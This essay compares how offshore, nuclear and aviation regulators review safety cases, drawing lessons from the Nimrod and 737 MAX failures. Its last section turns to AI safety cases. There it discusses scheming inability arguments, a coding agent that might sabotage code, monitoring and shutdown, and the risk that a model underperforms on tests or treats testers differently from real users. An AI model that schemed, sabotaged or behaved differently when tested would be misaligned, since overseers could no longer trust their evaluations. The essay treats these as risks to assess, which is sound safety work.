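Under this policy, assessors may let a case with one modest gap pass because rejection seems excessive, whereas a condition would at least have put the gap on record. NOPSEMA's assessors refer significant decisions to an internal compliance committee. The examples NOPSEMA gives are repeated rejections and rejections that could delay a project enough to attract attention from the media or ministers. The committee may support assessors who make an unpopular decision, but accepting a doubtful case could still be easier.

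### The British timetable

HSE and an environmental regulator assess British offshore safety cases together as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator (OMAR). OMAR's *Framework Diagram* (2021) allows 180 days to assess a case for a production installation, such as an oil platform. It allows 90 days for other installations, such as drilling rigs, and for material changes to an existing case.

| Step | Days for other installations and material changes | Days for production installations |
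|---|---|---|
| Initial review, possible return of the case, and written assessment instructions | 2–15 | 2–15 |
| Specialists respond to the instructions | 16–30 | 16–30 |
| Specialists start their topic guides and raise issues | 16–40 | 16–85 |
| Operator answers the issues | 17–59 | 17–104 |
| Stocktake of progress | 40–66 | 85–120 |
| Specialists finish their assessments | By 80 | By 170 |
| Managers prepare a recommendation | 81–85 | 171–175 |
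| Decision | 86–90 | 176–180 |

In the initial review, OMAR can send back a submission that has little prospect of acceptance within about two weeks, which saves specialists from working on it. HSE asks operators to fill in the review template themselves and include it with the case, which should help them find obvious gaps before OMAR does.

If the case goes forward, the assessment manager writes instructions for the specialists, and a more senior case manager approves them. The specialists have ten working days to say whether they agree, and after that they must keep to the scope in the instructions. This prevents a specialist from spending the whole period on a side issue. However, specialists agree to the scope at about the time they begin reading the case, and the timetable has no separate step for widening it. A corrosion specialist who, in week five, notices a strange assumption about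 evacuation may have trouble getting anyone to pursue it.

Specialists record their work in topic guides. HSE's *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance* covers 14 subjects, from diving to well engineering. HSE publishes the guides and strongly encourages operators to complete them in advance, which in its experience speeds up the assessment and improves the submissions. Operators therefore know many of the questions beforehand and are less likely to forget a familiar subject, but completing a guide will not reveal a hazard that it omits and the operator has not thought of.

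Operators also have to put the essential material in the safety case itself. In its 2006 *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, HSE explained that a reference to another document is not enough if the argument depends on its contents. This saves specialists working to a deadline from spending days collecting reports, but it doesn't guarantee that the operator has summarised those reports fairly.

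Specialists write up each problem they find as an assessment issue, in its own note. The operator has to answer formally, and the specialist can reject an inadequate reply. This makes it harder for an operator to avoid an awkward question by writing at length about easier ones. The specialist can't complete the topic guide until the operator has resolved the issues.

At the stocktake, the assessment manager checks whether late or inadequate answers could delay the decision. The case manager and then the operator must agree to any extension. An operator could refuse, but it would be asking for a decision while the specialists still had doubts.

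Someone in a separate role makes the final decision. Finely balanced decisions have their own procedure. Specialists must describe these decisions in the topic guide so that the decision maker can see where the assessors hesitated. After the decision, the operator revises the safety case to include its clarifications and answers to the issues raised.

### Parts the regulator has already accepted

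British specialists do not have to reassess information the regulator has already accepted. If an operator makes a material change, HSE assesses only the parts of the safety case that cover it. NOPSEMA's assessors also focus on the reason for a revision. For revisions other than the five-yearly ones, they choose topics based on what changed and how much.

This encourages operators to make improvements, because they can replace a pump without reopening the argument about the whole platform. It could also encourage them to present one large change as a series of small ones. Australian operators must submit a revision if several modifications together would significantly change the overall risk of major accidents. But NOPSEMA leaves the operator to establish what counts as significant, and the operator can make lesser changes under its own procedures. A company that fails to submit a required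 revision can face criminal and civil penalties. The Minister for Resources wanted these to be large enough that companies would not see them as a cost of doing business.

Regulators in both countries also refuse to assess two overlapping submissions for the same facility at once. The operator has to combine its changes or wait, so assessors always know which version of the case to compare with the new one.

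If NOPSEMA rejects a revision, the old safety case stays in force. That is reasonable when the operator wanted to do something new, because it can carry on as before. But if the operator revised the case because the old one was out of date, NOPSEMA also has to consider withdrawing its acceptance of the old case. Assessors who find a fault outside the proposed change can also ask the operator to revise the case in force.

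Some assumptions may go unexamined in all of these reviews, because nobody sampled them at the start and no later change affected them. In Australia, the operator must submit a revised case every five years, even if it has submitted other revisions since the last one. NOPSEMA's assessors then again choose at least three topics, so they can examine something earlier assessors left out.

British operators carry out their own "thorough review" at least every five years and send a summary to the regulator. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator (OMAR) may inspect these reviews but neither assesses nor formally accepts them, according to its *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019). For example, a platform's original safety case might assume that its gas contains no hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and can corrode equipment, but years later the wells might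 begin to produce it. The operator's reviewers should notice, and OMAR tells its inspectors to look for this kind of change. If the reviewers miss it, an outsider will probably find it only if inspectors happen to choose that subject. OMAR can also order an extra thorough review, and is most likely to do so when it suspects that the safety case no longer matches the installation.

### Independent verification in Britain

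British operators must also have an independent verifier, who checks safety-critical equipment at the start and throughout the installation's life. This covers any part whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, and any part meant to prevent or limit one. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (UK Government, 2015), verifiers can't examine anything they are or have been responsible for, and they must be sufficiently independent of the management system responsible for what they examine.

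Potter and Holroyd (2017) recount in *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification* that Britain introduced certification in 1971 after the loss of the Sea Gem drilling rig. The government appointed six certifying bodies, and operators chose one and paid it. After Piper Alpha, verification replaced certification, and operators became responsible for ensuring that their verifiers were competent. The four main verifiers in 2017 had all been certifying bodies. A verifier that depends on operators for work has a commercial reason not to challenge them, even if it meets the legal test of independence.

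Potter and Holroyd, who worked for HSE, were more concerned about a technical weakness. Verifiers did not always have an up-to-date view of how the equipment they checked related to the major hazards in the safety case. A verifier without that view might confirm that every item on the list worked without noticing that something was missing from it. They give the example of Interocean 2, a rig that sank under tow around the time of Piper Alpha. The study of whether the rig would stay afloat after damage had used standard assumptions about a collision with a ship. In the accident, the towline was lost, and shifting cargo sheared off deck vents that led into a very large space inside the rig.

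HSE tried to address this weakness in a pilot project. Specialists from several disciplines read the safety case and the verification records together, looking for two or three events with severe consequences that the operator might be managing badly. They preferred novel hazards particular to the installation, especially where the reasoning had gaps between disciplines. Inspectors then questioned the verifier and the operator about those events, tracing each hazard to the equipment meant to control it and the checks on that equipment. Potter and Holroyd report that the method consistently improved understanding and reduced risk, but they give no figures. Even so, it fills an important gap in the desk assessment by letting inspectors test whether the operator's and verifier's staff understand the hazards in the safety case.

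### Comparison with nuclear assessment

British nuclear inspectors have the most freedom to follow a problem wherever it leads, while the offshore rules give operators a clearer idea of when they will get a decision.

| | Australian offshore | British offshore | British nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always checked | General compliance, identification of major accident events, critical controls, safety management and workforce involvement | Whether the submission is good enough to go to specialists | The top-level claims |
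| Sampled | At least three topics for new cases and five-yearly revisions, with two on major accident events where possible | Matters in the assessment instructions, and only the changed parts of a revised case | A few narrow topics, followed down to the evidence |
| Who chooses | The lead assessor | The assessment manager, with the case manager's approval | The inspector |
| Time limit | 90 days for a new case and 30 for a revision, unless NOPSEMA proposes a longer timetable | 90 days, or 180 for production installations, unless OMAR and the operator agree an extension | No standard limit, but operators typically plan for three months |
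| Default when doubt remains | Reject the case, after a chance to resubmit | Pursue each issue with the operator, and use a special procedure if the decision is finely balanced | Seek improvements and consider withholding permission |

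## When partial review missed the decisive claim

A British military aircraft caught fire in mid-air in 2006, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Someone outside the manufacturer was responsible for checking the safety of each type, but the most important claim got very little scrutiny in both cases. Official inquiries later worked out why.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod maritime reconnaissance aircraft, had just refuelled in the air over Afghanistan when fuel ignited in a bay low in the fuselage. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. The danger had built up over two decades as the manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air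 system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

The safety case should have caught this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod completed the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case depended on the claim that every hazard that could destroy the aircraft had been found and controlled.

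The safety case listed the fire hazard as H73, so a reviewer needed no special insight to find it. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both, according to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave found that at the 2004 handover meetings, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how much work was unfinished. The ministry's team later rated H73 "tolerable", on a basis he called manifestly inadequate.

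QinetiQ never clarified its role. It sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting and signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

QinetiQ took no sample, and even a crude one would probably have shown that the work was unfinished. If 40% of the hazards are open, a reviewer who picks five at random has about a 92% chance of picking at least one open hazard. It might not have been H73, but it would have given the reviewer a reason to ask for a list of all the others.

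According to Haddon-Cave, almost everyone involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of successful flying. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, he recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the permanent refuelling equipment was much younger than the aircraft and the RAF had been flying the fleet harder since the late 1990s.

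The Nimrod also had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which people had come to accept as normal. In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". An adviser who had read the incident records before the hazard list would have had good reason to open H73 first. The engineers and crews at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, could have told the adviser about the leaks, but they had no part in writing the safety case and very few knew it existed.

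### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that can push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail, activated when it shouldn't have.

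American aircraft certification mostly requires manufacturers to show that they comply with detailed regulations, so it is not a safety case regime. But Boeing also had to produce safety assessments that rested on assumptions and evidence, and the FAA had to decide which of them to examine itself, much as an inspector does with a safety case.

The decisive claim was Boeing's assumption that pilots would immediately correct MCAS if it wrongly pushed the nose down. A false activation would be a nuisance if they did, but if they didn't, one broken sensor could bring down the aircraft. This was because MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the wing to the airflow, and it could repeat its command after the pilots had countered it. The FAA (2021) later named both features as safety issues.

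The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined how this passed certification. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team traced the assumption about pilots to the FAA's own guidance and noted that Boeing had used it for other models, so it must have looked settled. But MCAS itself was new to the 737 and changed a lot during development. Boeing first designed it for high-speed turns, then modified it to act at low speeds too, which turned a fairly benign function into a much more aggressive one.

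The team found that Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents as MCAS changed, and had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. The documents were so long and fragmented that the team had trouble telling whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. A reviewer who examined any one of them in depth could have found a consistent account of an earlier or partial version of MCAS.

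The FAA had also delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was concerned that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. It did not object to delegation itself, which is common around the world. The responsible FAA office was short of specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft. Any reviewer who delegates needs some knowledge of every topic to decide which ones are safe to hand over.

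The FAA board that evaluates pilot training knew even less. The description of MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual during certification, so the board did not fully understand the function and could not properly assess what training pilots needed.

Boeing had assumed that pilots could respond to an MCAS error in about four seconds, but its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to one in simulators, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. A reviewer who asked for the simulator results behind the four-second figure might have found the problem in an afternoon, if Boeing had handed them over. An assessor who took the company's figures as correct, as Australian offshore assessors generally do, would have had no reason to ask for those results.

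Better sampling wouldn't have fixed everything, because managers can set aside experts' conclusions even when the experts pick the right topic and reach the right answer. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" as well as faulty technical assumptions. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reported that the committee also found FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest.

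The decisive claim is also much easier to find after a crash. The international team spent two weeks on Boeing's certification documents and knew from the start to look at MCAS. A reviewer in 2016 would have had to pick it out from among new engines, structural changes, new winglets and electronically controlled spoilers. The usual criteria would still have pointed to MCAS, because it was new to the aircraft, had changed late and relied on one sensor, and because its safety depended on how fast a surprised pilot could react.

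### How sampling fails and what regulators do about it

The Nimrod safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fire started. A reviewer can't find an omission like that by sampling pages, however many they read. To catch omissions, the nuclear regulator has inspectors list what they expect before reading, and NOPSEMA always examines how the operator identified its hazards. Both methods would probably have exposed the Nimrod omission, since an aircraft engineer would expect some protection where fuel runs close to hot pipes. They would have worked less well on MCAS, because a training specialist whose expectations came from earlier 737s would have found nothing missing from the manual.

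Haddon-Cave's remedy was to give front-line operators and maintainers a major role in writing the case. They know how the equipment behaves in use, including the faults everyone has learned to tolerate. This is a very good remedy for an old system but a much weaker one for a new design, which nobody has operated yet.

Other decisive claims are in the document but are described in a way that discourages reviewers from checking them. H73 was "tolerable", and Boeing's assumption about pilots was standard. Certification rules also let manufacturers skip assessing parts of an existing design that a change does not affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had followed this rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects.

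The few samples that nuclear inspectors take from areas of lower significance are a useful deterrent, but they are unlikely to find one particular false label. If a company has wrongly labelled one of 50 hazards as minor, two random samples will include it only 4% of the time. It would be more efficient for an inspector to go through all 50, pick out those that could kill people if the label were wrong, and ask for the reason behind each of those ratings. For aircraft, the international team recommended a more thorough approach, evaluating every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including its crew. That would catch more, but it would take up much of the time that partial reassessment is meant to save.

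Reviewers can also miss problems that fall between their areas of responsibility. The ministry relied on an adviser whose role nobody had defined. At the FAA, the test pilots who worked on certification and the pilots who evaluated airline operations might not know much about each other's field. Dallas's advice to agree on boundaries at the start is sensible and takes little effort, but MCAS changed later. Somebody would have to tell the specialists about each design change so that they could revisit their boundaries. HSE's pilot project with mixed teams seems the better remedy, because the same team follows a hazard across specialties, but it takes several specialists away from other work at the same time.

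Haddon-Cave complained that auditors of military safety cases tended to look at the process rather than the substance. During the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, a former railway inspector had similarly told Lord Cullen that railway auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. This happens because an auditor can check that a hazard has a number, an owner and a signature without knowing whether fuel can reach the duct.

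The deep slice is the obvious remedy, and a strong one for whatever the reviewer selects. A slice through H73 would have led someone to inspect the pipes in the bay itself. But deep slices take technical expertise, and the FAA didn't have enough. The British government also created an independent military airworthiness authority after the accident. In *Nimrod Review*, a public statement from December of that year, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the acceptance of 80 of 84 recommendations, including this one. Independence makes it easier for reviewers to object, but QinetiQ's conduct shows that it doesn't ensure they read what they are reviewing.

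The evidence that companies prepare for samples they can predict is thinner and comes from people who work on offshore safety cases, since neither accident is a clear example. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, argued that a safety case should describe the management system the workforce uses, "not that described to meet the needs of the assessment templates". Presumably they had seen cases written for the templates. Choosing an unexpected topic, such as NOPSEMA's third, adds almost no work but has a limited effect, because the biggest risks have to take up most of the review and everybody knows what those are. Talking to the workforce is a better check, because a company can rewrite a chapter for an assessor much more easily than it can change how people do their jobs.

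### Evidence that assessment reduces risk

Accidents give a one-sided picture of outside review because nobody holds an inquiry into a review that worked. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) is a broader test, though HSE was partly evaluating its own work. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed 78 people, mostly managers, at 25 companies, collected 1,102 questionnaires from offshore workers, and estimated what the regulations had cost. HSE's own staff analysed the assessment records and the risk figures.

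The headline result was a predicted 70% fall in deaths. HSE found 13 safety cases with enough data to compare the risk before and after the operators' planned improvements. Across these installations, expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

HSE cautioned that the figures were the operators' own estimates and assumed that operators would finish all the planned work. It acknowledged that it had chosen the 13 cases because they contained usable data and had not tested whether they represented the industry. It also noted that some of the improvements were commercially motivated or a response to Piper Alpha itself, so operators might have made them without the regulations.

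The calculation also doesn't capture overlooked hazards, the kind of failure that matters most here. If an operator overlooks a hazard, it is missing from both the "before" and "after" figures. A safety case that had wrongly dismissed a hazard like H73 could still report a large reduction in risk.

By the end of March 1995, HSE had completed 92 assessments of existing installations and issued 588 notes about problems that would, or might, prevent acceptance. It traced what its notes had led to in a limited number of cases. About 10% produced tangible safety improvements, such as engineering changes. Another 45% made the operator clarify its argument, and the remaining 45% led the operator to supply more information.

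Some of the changes were substantial. The operator of one floating platform agreed to replace six mooring lines. The owner of a drilling rig failed to show that the risks to people on board were tolerable, then withdrew its safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. The major changes cost from about £10,000 to £8 million.

HSE also argued that operators work more carefully when they know somebody will probe their work, and that this indirect effect might be at least as large as the direct one. This is plausible, and some managers said so in interviews, but HSE could not measure it.

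The surveys were positive too. Managers widely supported the regulations, although many complained about the paperwork, and 72% of workers said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident about risk. It is hard to know how much weight to give that confidence, because almost a quarter of the workers thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE. The industry had also spent roughly £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on complying with the regulations by the end of 1995, so at least some people were likely to notice a difference.

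All of this is very weak evidence about sampling. HSE did not compare deep assessments with shallow ones, or compare different ways of choosing topics, and it had no count of the faults its assessors missed. A direct test would not be difficult to design. A regulator could plant known errors in a copy of a safety case and see how many the reviewers find, or give the same case to two separate teams and compare their results.

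Safety cases have kept growing. Thompson and Taylor, consultants at ERM, describe offshore cases of 800 to 1,000 pages, with more than 100 pages on the management system alone. Between the 1992 and 2015 versions of the offshore safety case regulations, the number of individual regulations rose from 17 to 41, and the number of schedules specifying what a case must contain rose from 8 to 14. Some of the required information, such as details about washbasins and room temperature, has little to do with major accidents. Thompson and Taylor don't want to abolish the regime, and they offer no data on whether the longer documents have affected safety.

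Thompson and Taylor attribute much of the growth in safety cases to the regulator, because each of its technical specialists wants enough detail in the case itself to judge their own subject. They would keep the major hazards and critical equipment in the main document and link to everything else in a database. That should make it easier to find the claims that the safety argument depends on. But it would help reviewers only if they could open the database and trace which version of each file the argument relied on. The FAA's experience with MCAS is a good reason to insist on both access and version tracing.

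### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer at MIT, has made the more basic criticism that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. On this view, a reviewer who samples the finished case sees only the evidence its writers thought to include, and may start to share their point of view.

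Haddon-Cave called safety cases like the Nimrod's self-fulfilling prophecies, because they were written to argue that an aircraft was safe rather than to find out what could make it unsafe. He was also wary of the diagrams that engineers use to set out these arguments. The top box usually states that the system is safe, and everything below it exists to support that statement. Some he had seen were yards long, and he thought people took false comfort from their complexity.

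He nevertheless considered safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, and wanted the military to keep them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" to make clear that they are about managing risk and do not assume safety. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, suggested that authors argue that the risks are under control and say where more work is needed. An author who has to list the remaining weaknesses will probably look harder for them. Renaming safety cases seems less likely to help, because the company still wants the same answer.

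A better defence of safety cases is that compliance-based regulation has the same problem. Boeing had to show that the 737 MAX was compliant, but did not have to write a safety case for it. Peter DeFazio, the chair of the House committee, pointed out that both Boeing and the FAA had concluded that the aircraft was compliant. Yet Boeing's engineers had accepted a convenient assumption about pilots, and the FAA had failed to challenge it. A safety case would at least have given Boeing a place to state that assumption next to the conclusion that depended on it, where a reviewer could have asked for the evidence.

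That defence works only if somebody asks. Kelly observed that a safety case needs one person with the skill to build the argument and another with the skill to attack it, and that the second is often missing. Reviewers can take on that role by writing a counter-case, which starts from the position that nobody has yet shown the system to be safe. This gives them a reason to look for evidence that the case's writers never sought, such as incident records, failed tests and the opinions of people who work with the system every day.

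## Finding the load-bearing claims in an AI safety case

A reviewer who wants to write a counter-case has to know which claims to attack. Prominence is a poor guide, since Boeing's assumption about pilots looked like a routine standard value. A reviewer can probably find the load-bearing claims in a day or two by taking these steps:

1. Fix the decision and the exact wording of the top claim.
2. Redraw the argument on one page, marking where the conclusion needs all of the supporting claims and where any one of them is enough.
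3. Write in the assumptions that the developer left unstated.
4. Suppose each claim is false, one at a time, and see what still stands.
5. Look for assumptions shared by legs that the developer presents as independent.
6. Rank the claims by their effect on the conclusion, how doubtful they are and how novel their subject is.

The steps come from several published methods, but the timetable is an estimate and does not include time for testing the chosen claims.

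### The decision and the top claim

How much a claim matters depends on the decision the safety case supports. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a trial safety case for RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write code for its products. The team first asked whether to deploy the agent, then changed the question to whether to fund more work on the controls. A reviewer would need evidence that the controls work before approving deployment. It might be enough for funding that the controls plausibly could work, but their cost would matter much more. The team acknowledged that it had not compared that cost with the expected benefits.

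RobotCorp's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The definition also counts harm over the whole life of the products the agent helps to build. Someone who read only the headline claim might think that a robot injuring workers two years later didn't count. Nobody had derived the 1 in 10,000 figure, which the team listed as an open problem, so a reviewer should also ask whether meeting it would be good enough.

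Stephen Barrett, who led the RobotCorp team, also led an outside review of a safety case that Google DeepMind had published. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reviewers obtain a definition of the harm, a description of the system and its surroundings, and the period for which the case is valid. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to write their own definition. A reviewer in that position should ask the developer whether the definition is right before doing any more analysis.

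### Redrawing the argument

Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, found an average of about 370 claims, doubts and pieces of evidence in six published cases. They estimated that assigning a confidence level to every part of a case that size would take 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. That allows five minutes for each piece of evidence, enough to record an opinion but not to read a test report. A reviewer with two days should therefore reduce the argument to perhaps 10 to 20 claims.

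At each step of the redrawn argument, the reviewer writes "all" if the step needs every supporting claim to hold, or "any" if one is enough. RobotCorp's case for its product code makes three claims: the agent lacks the ability to sabotage the code, checks on the code would catch any sabotage, and physical limits on the robots would prevent harm if bad code got through. If any one of these held completely, the harm would not happen, so this step gets an "any". The claim about code checks gets an "all", because the checks have to cover all the code, work independently of each other, catch attacks spread over several changes, and lead to a fast response.

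These marks are easy to get wrong when the developer argues that a model can't do something. DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The model would need to be as good at stealth as the best humans and have situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and how people oversee it. If both are necessary, a model that lacks either one is safe, so the developer can argue separately that the model lacks the stealth or that it lacks the situational awareness. A reviewer who finds a way to cause severe harm without stealth has defeated only the first argument.

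Sometimes the conclusion could be false even if all the supporting claims were true. One of the methods Diemert and Weber studied assigns this possibility a number, called leakage. A reviewer in a hurry can skip the number and ask at each step whether the claims could all be true and the conclusion false. If so, the developer has left out an assumption.

### Unstated assumptions

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a hypothetical argument about cyberattacks. The developer claims it will detect any new type of attack that uses its model and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five, and the model goes offline within one more day.

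The total stays at seven only if each team starts as soon as the previous one finishes. If monitoring raises the alarm on a Friday evening and nobody opens the safety case until Monday, the developer misses its deadline even though all three claims are true. The assumption that no time is lost between teams is what safety engineers call a side-claim. Barrett and his co-authors wrote it into the argument, along with a side-claim for each piece of evidence. For example, a successful shutdown drill supports the last claim only if the drill resembles a real emergency, in which managers may be under pressure to keep the model online.

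Their small argument has seven parts that need support, four of which are side-claims. A reviewer who checked only the three claims with evidence attached would miss more than half of what the conclusion depends on.

### Supposing each claim false

The reviewer now crosses out one claim at a time and works upwards to see which other claims fail. A claim that needs all the claims below it ("all") fails when one of them is crossed out, while a claim that needs only one of them ("any") holds as long as another one does.

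In the RobotCorp trial, Barrett and colleagues listed 18 doubts, 11 of which concerned the leg arguing that the agent was unable to sabotage code. Many of these would have defeated a case that relied on inability alone. But RobotCorp also had code checks and physical limits, so the team considered these doubts less serious and expected to delete the inability leg from later versions. A reviewer who divided time by the number of doubts would have spent most of it on that leg.

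The same idea works with numbers. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) describes setting the confidence in each claim to zero and then to one, while holding the others fixed, and recording how much the confidence in the conclusion changes. The results form a tornado-shaped bar chart, with the longest bars, which represent the most influential claims, at the top.

Crossing out claims one at a time can mislead reviewers when two legs of the argument depend on the same unwritten assumption, because each leg will seem to protect the conclusion if the other fails.

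### Assumptions that several legs share

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much it can matter whether protections fail independently. Suppose a developer has ten protections, each with a 10% chance of failing, and any one is enough to prevent a disaster. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, the same as with one protection. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques with seven possible failure modes and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them.

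Separate teams or products do not guarantee independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same software. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents using 23 models, and also found substantial shared failure. If a developer uses one AI model to check code and another to check the first model's work, the reviewer should ask for evidence that the two models make different mistakes.

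To find shared assumptions, the reviewer can list the tests, models, data and people behind each leg, then look for anything that appears under more than one leg. In the RobotCorp trial, the claims that the agent lacked stealth and that it lacked situational awareness depended on the same kind of test. In the cyberattack example, monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting down the model might all depend on the same team and budget.

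Shared assumptions are most damaging when any one of several claims is enough to support the conclusion. The developer is then relying on one claim to hold if another fails, but a false shared assumption could defeat both. If the conclusion needs every claim, a single failure already defeats it, so a second failure makes little difference.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe to release because it isn't capable of serious harm and, even if it were, the safeguards would prevent misuse. Either leg of this argument would be enough on its own. The reviewer estimates a 0.2 chance that the capability leg fails and a 0.1 chance that the safeguards leg fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that both legs fail is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

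But both legs rely on tests. The capability tests are informative only if the model did its best, and the safeguard tests only if it treats real users as it treated the testers. Both legs therefore depend on the assumption that tests show how the model really behaves. The reviewer thinks this is very likely true and gives it a 0.05 chance of being false. If it is false, both legs fail. If it is true, they fail independently with the chances above. The chance that the whole argument fails is therefore:

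0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.069

This probability is more than three times the 0.02 the reviewer would get by ignoring the shared assumption. It is the chance that the argument doesn't support its conclusion, not the chance of a disaster, because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is bad.

The reviewer can now set each claim to true and then to false:

| Claim | Chance that it fails | Chance that the whole argument fails if the claim is certainly true | Chance that the whole argument fails if the claim is false |
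|---|---|---|---|
| Tests show how the model really behaves | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 |
| The capability leg holds | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.145 |
| The safeguards leg holds | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The shared assumption matters most, even though it is the claim least likely to fail. Just halving the doubt about it would reduce the total doubt to about 0.045, a bigger improvement than removing all doubt about either leg. A reviewer who started with the most doubtful claim would have chosen the capability leg instead.

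### Where the figures come from and what survives if they are wrong

For the capability leg, a reviewer could look at how much earlier models' scores rose when testers tried harder or had better tools. For the safeguards leg, the reviewer may find records of how often outside red-teamers got past the safeguards. The shared assumption is harder to quantify, but comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use would help.

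Where there are no records, the figures have to come from expert judgement. Barrett and colleagues (2025) used a version of the Delphi method, a structured procedure for collecting and combining expert estimates. They had no human experts, so they used language models to simulate them. This approach is cheap and repeatable, but similar models may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

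The ranking in the example is fairly robust to errors in the figures. The shared assumption matters more than either leg whenever its chance of failing is greater than the product of the two legs' chances. That product is 0.02, so the shared assumption would still rank first if the reviewer's estimate of 0.05 were twice the true value. It would not rank first if both legs were twice as likely to fail as the reviewer thought, because the product would then be 0.08. A reviewer should try a few such changes before relying on the ranking. Whatever the figures, the shared assumption is the only one of the three claims whose failure alone would defeat the whole argument.

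The total of 0.069 deserves much less trust. Barrett and his co-authors calculated that 95% confidence in their seven-part cyberattack argument would require about 99.3% confidence in every part. With their illustrative figures, one method gave about 17% confidence and a more cautious one gave zero. Thorough developers also score worse under these methods, because every extra claim adds some doubt. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 13 of 19 safety practitioners viewed such calculations negatively and only one viewed them positively. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the approach the study used, recommend it for comparing parts of an argument, not for deciding how much to trust the whole. A reviewer should use the numbers in the same way and leave the total out of any headline.

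### Ranking the claims

Barrett and colleagues also proposed a formula for deciding which doubts developers should investigate first. The formula adds the probability that a doubt is justified to the gain in overall confidence from dispelling it, then divides the sum by the effort required. Developers can weight each factor differently. They address doubts about the argument's logic before using the formula, because resolving those doubts may change the argument's structure.

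The formula works badly on the two-leg example. With equal weights and equal effort, the capability leg scores 0.2 + 0.019 = 0.219, the safeguards leg 0.119 and the shared assumption only 0.05 + 0.049 = 0.099. The shared assumption is the most important claim, but it comes last because the formula counts probability twice, once by itself and once within the gain in confidence. The paper recommends testing different weights, but it is simpler to rank claims by the gain alone and use effort to choose between claims with similar gains.

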